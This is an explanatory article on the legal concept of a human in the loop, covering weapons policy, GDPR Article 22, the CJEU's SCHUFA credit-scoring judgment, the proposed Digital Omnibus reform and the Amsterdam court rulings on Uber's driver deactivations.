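# The human in the loop as a legal concept

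## What the law means by a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an otherwise automated decision before it takes effect. Many laws let companies and public bodies use software to help make decisions about people's credit, work, benefits or medical care if a person has some part in the outcome. Legislators word this condition differently in different laws and rarely spell out what the person must do, so courts and regulators have to judge whether a particular clerk, doctor or complaints officer meets it.

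A bank's scoring software might reject a thirty-year-old woman's online loan application because somebody entered her date of birth wrongly and the software treats her as a child. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) uses an error of this kind to explain why anyone would want a person in such a system, since somebody who looked at the applicant's photograph could spot the mistake. Whether anybody looks at it depends on where in the process the bank has placed people.

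A loan officer who reads the file before a refusal goes out is in the loop. She can see the photograph and the score and, if the bank allows it, can lend anyway. A risk manager who watches the totals while the software sends refusals by itself, and who can halt the system, is on the loop. He would notice if refusals doubled overnight, but not if one birth date were wrong. In a third arrangement, the software runs alone and a complaints officer sees the photograph only if the applicant complains. By then the applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to buy. Some writers call this officer a human out of the loop, which is confusing because others use the term only for processes in which no human takes part.

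### From control engineering to weapons and statutes

The loop was originally a control loop. An autopilot, for example, measures the state of the aircraft, compares it with a target, acts on the difference and measures again. Engineers in the field of supervisory control spent decades studying what people do in such systems. Thomas Sheridan, whose definition Rahwan quotes, described operators who programme a computer now and then and constantly receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop. In the usage lawyers later adopted, Sheridan's operator is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Computer scientists extended the phrase "human in the loop" to workers who label training data and anyone who marks an email as spam.

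Rahwan gives two reasons for putting a person into a system that affects other people. The person can catch and correct errors, and can answer for any harm. A person needs time, information and power to correct errors, but almost anyone can take the blame for harm.

In weapons policy, "human in the loop" became shorthand for a soldier who chooses each target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the governing American text and does not use the phrase. It requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. Interfaces must make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and must give them clear procedures for switching functions on and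 off. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Exemptions include certain supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

The Pentagon's definitions, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), classify weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can override it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the popular label "in the loop" fits the semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" fits the supervised one.

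Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original 2012 directive nor its 2023 replacement explains what an "appropriate" level of judgment is, or who decides. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that the sentence requiring appropriate judgment had not changed and that American diplomats had made it central to their position at the United Nations. The sentence may change now, since President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

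Officials still use the older phrase loosely. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official seems to have meant something wider than the doctrine's sense of the phrase, a commander who stays in charge.

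In Europe the phrase reached policy through ethics guidelines that an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019. The group listed three forms of oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Human in the loop meant that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group conceded is often neither possible nor desirable. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and can decide whether and when to use it. The Commission's 2020 White Paper gave examples of oversight, and *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) matches them with the labels. In the White Paper's examples, only a person may reject an application for social security benefits (in the loop). Software may reject a credit card application if a person can review the rejection afterwards (which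 the 2022 paper calls out of the loop). A driver can stop a driverless car that is no longer safe (on the loop). Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 then made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

By then the phrase itself had largely disappeared. *A Warm Body in the Loop*, by Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto (Verfassungsblog, 2025), reviews the terms EU legislators use instead. The AI Act uses "oversight", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, uses "intervention". The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, lets software take down a post but puts "appropriately qualified staff" in charge of the complaint. These terms describe different roles. The risk manager with the screen of totals, for example, carries out a kind of oversight but does not intervene in individual cases.

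### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law had the idea of a human in the loop long before it used the phrase. Article 15 of a 1995 directive was a provision against purely automated decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert describe it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get round. Article 22 of the GDPR is its direct successor.

Paragraph 1 gives every person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects him or her". The rule expressly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the rule clearly covers the loan case.

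Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions to the rule. The first covers decisions necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the data. The second covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, as long as that law also lays down suitable safeguards. The third covers decisions based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that lends online would rely on the contract or consent exception.

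Under paragraph 3, a controller that uses either of those two exceptions must provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", together with the right to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, paragraph 3 does not apply, and the legislature that wrote the statute chooses the safeguards. The preamble mentions human intervention for these decisions too, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is. Paragraph 4 adds that automated decisions may not rest on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The legal scholar Maja Brkan compared the whole article with Swiss cheese because of its gaps.

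The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, read paragraph 1 as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they do anything. In guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, it rejected another reading, suggested by the word "right", that a bank may automate refusals freely until a customer objects. Lazcoz and de Hert report that district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam have followed the Working Party's reading, though some scholars still dispute it.

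The harder question is what "solely" means. If a single click by a clerk were enough to make a decision less than solely automated, any organisation could easily avoid the prohibition. Some authors, citing German case law, expect that judges would accept such light involvement, but the Working Party did not accept it. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reports that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything that the person concerned has added. An employer remains subject to Article 22 if its employees merely rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, as IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes. As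 an example of a decision that is not solely automated, the Working Party described a bank that considers a borrower's credit score before granting a mortgage, with meaningful human involvement before it applies any decision to the borrower.

Guidelines of this kind do not bind courts, but they carry weight because the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed them, and because Lazcoz and de Hert see their central message in more recent judgments.

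The token-gesture test works better against employees who do not try than against those who try and still follow the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A reviewer may miss an error because the software raised no alarm, or accept a recommendation despite contrary evidence. The loan officer sees a photograph of an adult and a flag that reads "ineligible: age", and concludes that the photograph must belong to someone else. She may be competent, conscientious and fully authorised to lend. Lazcoz and de Hert cite Dan McQuillan's description of the usual setting, in which people deciding under pressure receive risk rankings whose reasoning they cannot question. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but the GDPR does not. An organisation could thus meet all the Working Party's conditions on paper while its reviewers almost never depart from the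 score. The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output, does not show whether reviewers are biased, since one would expect a rate near zero both from biased reviewers and from a very accurate system.

Article 22 is under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of a package to simplify digital law. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would abandon the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, kept that structure. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the governments then deadlocked over the wider reform and left it to the Irish presidency, which began in July 2026.

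### Before the decision, or on request

A human can have two different functions under Article 22. If a loan officer takes a real part in the decision before a loan is refused, the decision is not solely automated, so the prohibition does not apply and the bank needs no exception. If a complaints officer only reviews the refusal afterwards, the decision is still solely automated. It is lawful only because an exception applies, and her availability is one of the conditions of that exception.

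The arrangement that looks more protective leaves the applicant with fewer specific rights. If an officer took part beforehand, she cannot invoke paragraph 3 to demand human intervention, give her side or contest the outcome. The GDPR's special duties to tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind them also no longer apply. She keeps the general rights to see her data and have errors corrected, which would help with a wrong birth date if she thought to check it. Lazcoz and de Hert record that critics of the article argue organisations often add a nominal human to escape the duties to inform. She would struggle to prove this, because no individual right entitles her to learn whether an officer took part, or who it was.

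A human on request has different weaknesses. The review comes only after the harm, and the burden of seeking it falls on the applicant. Reuben Binns, whose work Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, points out that people differ greatly in the resources they have for a challenge. He adds that the reviewer will see only wrongful refusals, because nobody complains about a loan or benefit that the software wrongly granted.

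Regulators have nonetheless enforced this safeguard. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery platform, €2.6 million. Among other breaches, the company had relied on contractual necessity to manage its riders by algorithm but had not taken the measures that paragraph 3 requires.

### Semantic, organisational and procedural readings

Suppose the bank from the opening example now employs a clerk who confirms 300 automated refusals a day, which gives her about ninety seconds for each. Whether she meets the legal requirement for a human in the loop depends on how one interprets that requirement.

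On a semantic reading, a lawyer compares the facts with the words of the law to decide whether a person took part or the decision was "solely" automated. On the light-touch view that some authors draw from German case law, the clerk's confirmation is enough to put the bank outside Article 22. This approach offers certainty, because a lawyer can apply it from a flow chart of the process. It can also be strict if the legislature writes more demanding definitions. Schwemer and Koivisto suggest looking into whether the EU could consolidate its scattered provisions into clear definitions of oversight, intervention and review, for narrower laws to rely on. But a definition has to cover the ways in which organisations will try to satisfy it with minimal effort, and "solely" plainly does not.

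An organisational reading looks at the post that the person holds: its authority, the competence it requires, and the time and incentives that come with it. The Working Party, for example, calls for someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". Applied to the clerk, this means checking whether her login lets her approve a loan that the software has rejected, and whether she knows enough about the score to disagree with it. This is better than counting clicks. However, the formula mentions neither time nor incentives, and a clerk with full authority, ninety seconds per file and a manager who discourages overrides will behave much like a clerk with no authority.

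A procedural reading defines human involvement by the step at which the person acts, the information she has, the record she leaves and the route of appeal. In the White Paper's two examples, a person must review a social security rejection before it takes effect, while a later review is enough for a credit card rejection. Lazcoz and de Hert also favour procedure, but of a broader kind. They would treat human intervention less as an individual entitlement and more as part of the controller's duty to account for itself. Organisations would plan the human's role in a data protection impact assessment, a documented analysis of the risks of a particular use of personal data, and would keep checking whether the role was still meaningful. An organisation can still follow a procedure without meaningful review, because a log can record that the clerk opened the applicant's photograph but not whether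 she thought about it.

What the applicant can do about the refusal depends on which reading applies. On a lax semantic reading, the clerk counts as a human decision-maker and she has no claim under Article 22. On an organisational reading, she may be able to show that the clerk could not have helped her. The decision would then be solely automated, and the bank would have to point to an exception and give her the rights in paragraph 3. A procedural reading would help her if nobody had to look at the photograph before the refusal went out, even if the clerk had full power to reverse it.

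The test a court applies affects what the bank has to pay for and keep on file. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank that relies on its clerk needs evidence of her part in the decision. A login record might satisfy a court that reads the law semantically. A court that looked at her post would want her training file, her software permissions and probably her daily quota. To satisfy a procedural test, the bank would need a record of this application showing when the clerk opened it and what was on her screen.

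## The SCHUFA credit score and the question of who decides

The bank whose clerk confirms 300 refusals a day runs its own scoring software, but German lenders often buy a score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that collects data from more than 10,000 businesses. According to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*, people in Germany need a SCHUFA report to rent a flat, open a bank account or buy a car on finance. The agency groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that she will repay as they did. It calculates six scores for different industries from more than 250 criteria (Blasek, 2025).

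### A refused loan and a trade secret

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it would not say which elements went into hers or how they were weighted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplies information and that its business partners make the decisions.

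Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision that Article 22 covers. If SCHUFA made no such decision, it did not owe OQ this information.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ took the matter to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The judges doubted SCHUFA's argument, noting that a score normally determines whether and on what terms a lender will contract with somebody. They also saw that OQ might never get an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA, which knew the weights, denied making the decision, and the lender that made it did not know them. In October 2021 they asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws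 strongly" on it.

### Why the score counted as a decision

The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, it treated the decision, its automation and its effect on the person as separate conditions of Article 22(1).

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court inferred a broad meaning from the regulation's reference to effects and from its preamble, which provides that a decision "may include a measure". A calculated probability that somebody will repay can affect that person in many ways, so the Court held that the concept is wide enough to include it.

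The Court dealt with the word "solely" in a single paragraph. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated. The judges looked at how SCHUFA produces the score and did not ask whether anyone at the bank considered it afterwards.

The Court of Justice located the significant effect in the bank's response to the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice therefore held that the score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, and classified the agency's calculation as a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the outcome thus depends on a finding of fact by the national court.

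The Court supported this reading by pointing to the article's purpose. If the score counted only as preparation and the lender's refusal as the decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency would escape the limits on automated decisions, and the applicant could not obtain the logic behind her score. Even if the lender's refusal fell under Article 22, the lender generally would not have that logic to give her.

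Like the Working Party, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful wherever lenders relied on it strongly, unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law met the exception for decisions authorised by national law, because the relevant provision regulates the use of a score but not its creation. The Court added that any national law authorising such decisions must include at least the rights listed in Article 22(3).

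### One loop, two organisations

Suppose a loan officer at the bank reads every file and signs every refusal. If she plays a real part in the decision, the bank's decision is not solely automated. But SCHUFA, which sent her the score, may still have taken an automated decision about the applicant. It has done so if she refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but not if she weighs the score against income and savings and often lends despite a low score.

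SCHUFA's duties thus depend on the conduct of people it does not employ and whose files it does not see. Its own reviewers can give an applicant only limited help, however many it hires. A SCHUFA employee could correct a default recorded against the wrong person and recalculate the score, but she cannot grant the loan. The loan officer can grant it but cannot see the score's weights, so she has little to go on if she suspects that the score is wrong. Article 22(3) provides for intervention "on the part of the controller", but here there are two controllers, and each has only part of the means needed. An applicant may have to persuade SCHUFA to change the score and then ask the bank to reconsider.

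She at least has a better claim to an explanation than OQ had in 2018. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that pleads trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The outline that SCHUFA gave OQ would probably fail this standard.

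### Proving that a bank "draws strongly"

The CJEU set no threshold for strong reliance. It did not need one, because the case included a finding of refusal "in almost all cases". Later claimants have had no such finding, and German courts have disagreed about what they must prove.

In May 2024, the Regional Court in Leipzig interpreted the CJEU's ruling as requiring only an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome, and prohibited the automated calculation and forwarding of scores, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The Regional Court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance.

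Higher courts have been stricter. In June 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough (OLG Nürnberg, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). On 14 July 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Munich gave detailed reasons in an advisory order (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). In such an order, German appeal judges tell a claimant why they intend to dismiss an appeal without a hearing and invite a reply within two weeks. The panel was unanimous, but the order is not a final ruling.

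The Munich claimant wanted SCHUFA to stop scoring him by purely automated means and to stop sending such scores to its partners. He did not name any contract he had lost because of his score, and the judges held that his claim failed for this reason. On their reading, Article 22 protects people from being subjected to a decision, and a score that stays inside the agency affects nobody. The CJEU had moved responsibility from the lender to the agency only for cases where the lender's decision actually depends on the score. National courts must check this each time by asking whether the person who decides still has a choice or whether anything besides the score influences the result.

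They doubted that most loans meet this test. German law requires lenders to examine a borrower's ability to pay, which means considering income, assets and security such as a mortgage. SCHUFA also sends lenders the facts behind the score. In this claimant's case, those included past payment problems, which he did not dispute, and a bank might well have refused him for that alone. A score probably matters most when the lender knows nothing about the applicant's payment history.

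Lenders and sellers also react differently to the same information. A mail-order company that receives a bad report usually still sells but wants payment in advance. The claimant himself had obtained a telephone contract. Whether a score is a decision or mere information could therefore depend on which company receives it from SCHUFA.

A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not by itself prove that a bank relies strongly on the score, just as a low override rate does not prove automation bias. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 such applicants, most of them may have unpaid debts on record, and the bank might have refused them without any score. Isolating the score's influence would require comparing them with applicants who have low scores but clean payment records.

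It is less clear why the applicant should have to make this comparison. She sees only her own refusal letter, while the bank has the files and the agency has the model, and neither has a reason to volunteer them. She also has a right to learn from the agency how the score is calculated only if the score determined the outcome, which is what she is trying to prove. The Munich approach reopens part of the gap that the CJEU wanted to close. The Leipzig approach avoids this difficulty, but it would also stop an agency from scoring people for lenders who treat the score as one factor among several.

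The Munich judges suggested that SCHUFA could solve the problem by requiring its partners by contract not to base a decision exclusively on a negative score and always to consider something else. This requirement is weaker than the CJEU's. A bank that glances at each applicant's salary and still refuses nearly everyone with a low score would comply with the contract while drawing strongly on the score. For the clause to have much effect, SCHUFA would have to check how often its partners lend to people with low scores, which the judges did not suggest.

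Data protection authorities can investigate matters that an applicant cannot. In September 2025 the Austrian authority acted on complaints against the credit agency KSV1870, brought with the help of the privacy campaign group noyb. It prohibited the agency from calculating and transmitting the complainant's score for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The order puts KSV1870 under pressure to find out how its customers use its scores. The Hamburg authority also applied the SCHUFA principles to the financial sector that year, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

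### Recommendations and early stages

Credit scoring is one case of a wider pattern in which software acts early in a process and a person finishes it. An employer's software might rank 500 job applicants and pass the top 20 to a recruiter, who reads those files carefully and picks one. If "the decision" means the choice of whom to hire, a human made it, but nobody looked at the other 480 applications.

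Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale examined multi-stage decision processes before the SCHUFA ruling, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They noted that an automated step near the start can rule out some outcomes regardless of what people do later, and that a process with adequate human input overall may still be fully automated for some of the people in it. Focusing on the final step can hide this. They doubted that courts would find one clear and consistent interpretation for all such systems.

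The argument for reading "decision" widely is that the law should apply to whichever step determines the outcome for a person. The SCHUFA judgment supports this reading, since the Court defined a decision by its effects and refused to treat the score as merely preparatory. The same reasoning would cover the filter that removes the 480 and a recommendation that an official accepts almost every time. Within weeks, Austria's highest administrative court applied the judgment to a job centre's scoring of unemployed people, and the Dutch data protection authority has advised on software that selects people for checks.

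There are two main objections. The first is that the Court linked the gap in protection to a situation with three parties, in which no single organisation held all the information. An employer that runs its own ranking software knows both how the ranking works and what happened to each applicant, so it can explain its decisions. The second is that the word "solely" would lose its function. Software influences so many decisions that an employer or a bank would need a legal exception for almost all of them, even if a competent person made the final choice.

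The test of strong reliance answers much of this second worry, because a recommendation would count as a decision only if the reviewer hardly ever departs from it for her own reasons. Such a reviewer would often fail the existing test of meaningful involvement anyway, so a wide reading changes little for recommendations inside one organisation. It changes more for early filters. No reviewer neglected the 480 files, because the employer never assigned anyone to review them, and the recruiter's careful work on the other 20 makes the process look human.

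### The proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission proposed its reform, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission wanted to replace Article 22's prohibition and its three exceptions with a list of the same three cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The logical difference is small, because a rule that allows something only in listed cases forbids it in all others. The change could matter more in court, where claimants like the one in Munich rely on Article 22 as a personal right.

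The change to the contract exception is more important. The Working Party's guidelines treat automation as unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank that could employ loan officers would therefore have trouble showing that it needs to refuse people automatically. Under the Commission's text, a solely automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

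There is a reasonable case for this. A person could in principle make almost any loan decision, so a very strict test would leave the exception with hardly any use, and a lender that answers applications within seconds at any hour cannot have an officer review each one. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi disagreed in an interview with Vorniceanu (2026) in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. She argued that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it.

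The change would let a bank refuse a loan without an officer first reading the file and without the applicant's explicit consent. The applicant could still demand human intervention afterwards, but it would have the weaknesses of any review that she has to request.

The SCHUFA test would remain, since the proposal does not define "decision", but credit agencies might still benefit. The contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a" controller, so an agency could argue that its score is necessary for the loan contract with the bank. A looser idea of necessity would strengthen that argument.

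The national governments' first compromise draft, from February 2026, removed the Commission's change, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. Part of the idea was back in the draft of 21 May. The preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) keeps the present structure but adds that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could take it. Under the preamble, companies should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but this comparison does not include a decision by a loan officer.

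The governments settled their joint position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises the agreed changes, from research data to cookie banners, but does not mention automated decisions. That omission would fit an amendment no larger than the one in the May draft. Negotiations on the final law can start once the European Parliament has its own position, which is due in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its present wording.

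## Uber's driver deactivations and what counts as a real review

Uber's fraud software flagged drivers, Uber employees reviewed the flags, and the drivers lost their accounts. Two Amsterdam courts considered whether the review was real enough to take these decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and they disagreed. The CJEU did not need to ask a similar question in the SCHUFA case, about what a loan officer does with a score. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for blocking drivers without any review.

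### How Uber closed an account

Uber's fraud-detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules and flagged possible cases. According to Uber's account, as summarised by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, two members of an operational risk team then took over. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* notes that they also drew on their own knowledge and experience, and that Uber closed the account only if both agreed. By the time the team, which worked in Kraków, looked at a file, the driver might already have had a warning and a temporary block.

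In principle, this is a much better review than the bank clerk's, who confirms 300 refusals a day. The reviewers had instructions to look beyond the flag, and either of them could prevent a deactivation by disagreeing.

Four drivers from Britain and Portugal lost their accounts in this way. Uber told each of them that it had found fraud and that its decision was final, but only the third driver's message described the alleged fraud. With the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps platform workers obtain their data, the four went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They wanted to know how the company had reached its decisions and argued that software alone had made them.

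### The ruling of 2021

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the review and held that the decisions were not solely automated. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) attributes this result to a rule of Dutch civil procedure, under which courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's account of its risk team, so the judges did not ask for evidence of how the two employees worked. Gellert and colleagues thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

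The drivers therefore had no right to learn the logic of the fraud software. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber had not told two of them what fraud it suspected, but the court ordered it to show them the personal data behind its decisions so that they could check them.

The drivers probably could not have contested Uber's account in any detail, since the reviewers worked in an office in another country and only Uber had their files. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, ADCU and Worker Info Exchange objected that drivers now had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand information about it. The claimant who sued SCHUFA in Munich had a similar problem.

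In a separate case on 14 April 2021, the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers within a week because it considered their dismissals solely automated, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. Uber had not taken part in that case, and IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes its complaint that this was a default judgment, "automatic and not considered". Within five weeks, the court had classified Uber's deactivations both as human decisions and as automated ones. Each result depended on one side not contesting the other's claims, and nobody had examined what the reviewers did.

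### What the Court of Appeal found missing

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023, this time in a dispute over the quality of the review. It held that Uber had deactivated three of the four drivers by automated means alone, in breach of Article 22.

The court found that Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome. Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had, as the passages quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* show. There was no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for other drivers whose accounts had depended on a conversation with the team after a warning and a temporary block. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

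The court found that Uber had given it no way to tell whether the two employees had read each driver's trip records closely or rubber-stamped the flags, and it held this against Uber.

The District Court was satisfied with a description of the roles and rules in Uber's workflow, namely two employees, protocols and a unanimous vote. The Court of Appeal, examining the same workflow, asked who held those roles and what they had done in these particular cases. Its questions about qualifications reflect an organisational reading of Article 22, and its questions about contact with drivers reflect a procedural one. Uber would probably have won again on a purely semantic reading, because people undoubtedly took part.

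Uber could easily have produced better evidence if its reviewers had kept notes. A short record on each file of what they had looked at besides the flag would have answered the first question, and their training records would have answered the second. The share of flags that reviewers dismissed might have been the most persuasive figure. If reviewers clear one flagged driver in four, their work plainly changes outcomes, but a share near zero would have been as ambiguous as any other low override rate.

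Summaries of the case can be unreliable. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the gaps in Uber's evidence but then presents the 2021 outcome, that there was meaningful human intervention in every case, as the appeal court's ruling. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, states that the Court of Appeal overturned the first ruling on this point.

### The driver whom Uber interviewed

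Uber said it had held a personal interview with the third driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The Court of Appeal found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. The third driver therefore lost, although the software and the team were the same.

As in 2021, an uncontested statement decided the case, but the driver's silence is better evidence here. A driver knows whether an interview took place and can deny it if it did not. The four drivers in 2021 could not know what two people in Kraków had read, so their failure to contradict Uber on that point proved very little.

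An interview also gives the reviewers information that the software did not have. Suppose the software flags a long detour. A reviewer who sees only the route and the fare in the trip data will tend to agree with the software. The driver can say that the police had closed a bridge or that the passenger wanted to stop at a pharmacy, and the reviewer can check.

There are fair objections to giving an interview so much weight. A loan officer can make a real decision from a file without meeting the applicant, and Article 22(1) does not require a hearing. A company could also satisfy a court with just a five-minute call after its reviewers have decided. BDK Advokati concludes from the case that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before a decision. That seems to go further than the judgment, since the court used the interview as evidence of a human decision and could presumably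 have accepted other evidence.

Because the interview counted as human intervention, the Court of Appeal did not find that Uber had wrongly refused this driver information about the automated part of the process. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the appeal rulings, criticises the court for limiting the right to such information to solely automated decisions. The judges conceded that the Dutch text of Article 15 could also cover partly automated decisions, but preferred a narrow reading based on the English and French versions. Metikoš replies that those versions also allow the broad reading, and that the Austrian data protection authority had adopted it in 2020. Under the Dutch ruling, a driver whom Uber interviews because of a fraud flag may never learn what triggered the flag.

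### Who must prove that a review was real

Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on certain facts must prove them, unless a special rule or fairness requires a different division of the burden of proof. A driver who claims that nobody really reviewed the case would therefore have to prove it. But Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require the controller to demonstrate compliance, which suggests that the controller should have to prove the review was real. Zwenne (2023) set these provisions side by side in the course slides *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG* and asked whether the Court of Appeal's Uber ruling had partly reversed the burden of proof.

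Zwenne left the question open, but the outcome suggests that the burden of proof fell on Uber, at least in effect. The three drivers disputed the review without showing that it was empty, and Uber lost because it could not show that the review had substance.

The District Court had been explicit about this three weeks earlier, in a class action against Facebook that Zwenne also discusses. It held that the GDPR departs from the general rule and that the controller must prove that its processing is lawful. One reason was that the relevant facts lay mainly within Facebook's domain. The claimants still had to specify which processing they meant, and their argument that two other Facebook companies shared responsibility failed because they had not done so.

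A workable division of the burden of proof for human review would follow the same lines. The driver would have to identify a decision, show that it had serious effects and dispute that anyone properly reviewed it. The company would then have to produce evidence of the review. One objection is that a company that reviewed a case honestly could lose years later because nobody wrote anything down, but only the company was in a position to keep a record.

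The higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg were less favorable to people who sued SCHUFA, partly because the facts differed. The Uber drivers could point to closed accounts and terminated contracts, while the Munich claimant named no contract he had lost. Uber also ran both the software and the review, so a single company held all the evidence.

### Penalty payments of €4,000 a day

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers who had won. According to Metikoš, Uber had to disclose the factors it had taken into account and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The judges answered that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary, because Uber could disclose part of the information and still protect its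 secrets.

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, Uber by then owed them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of penalties.

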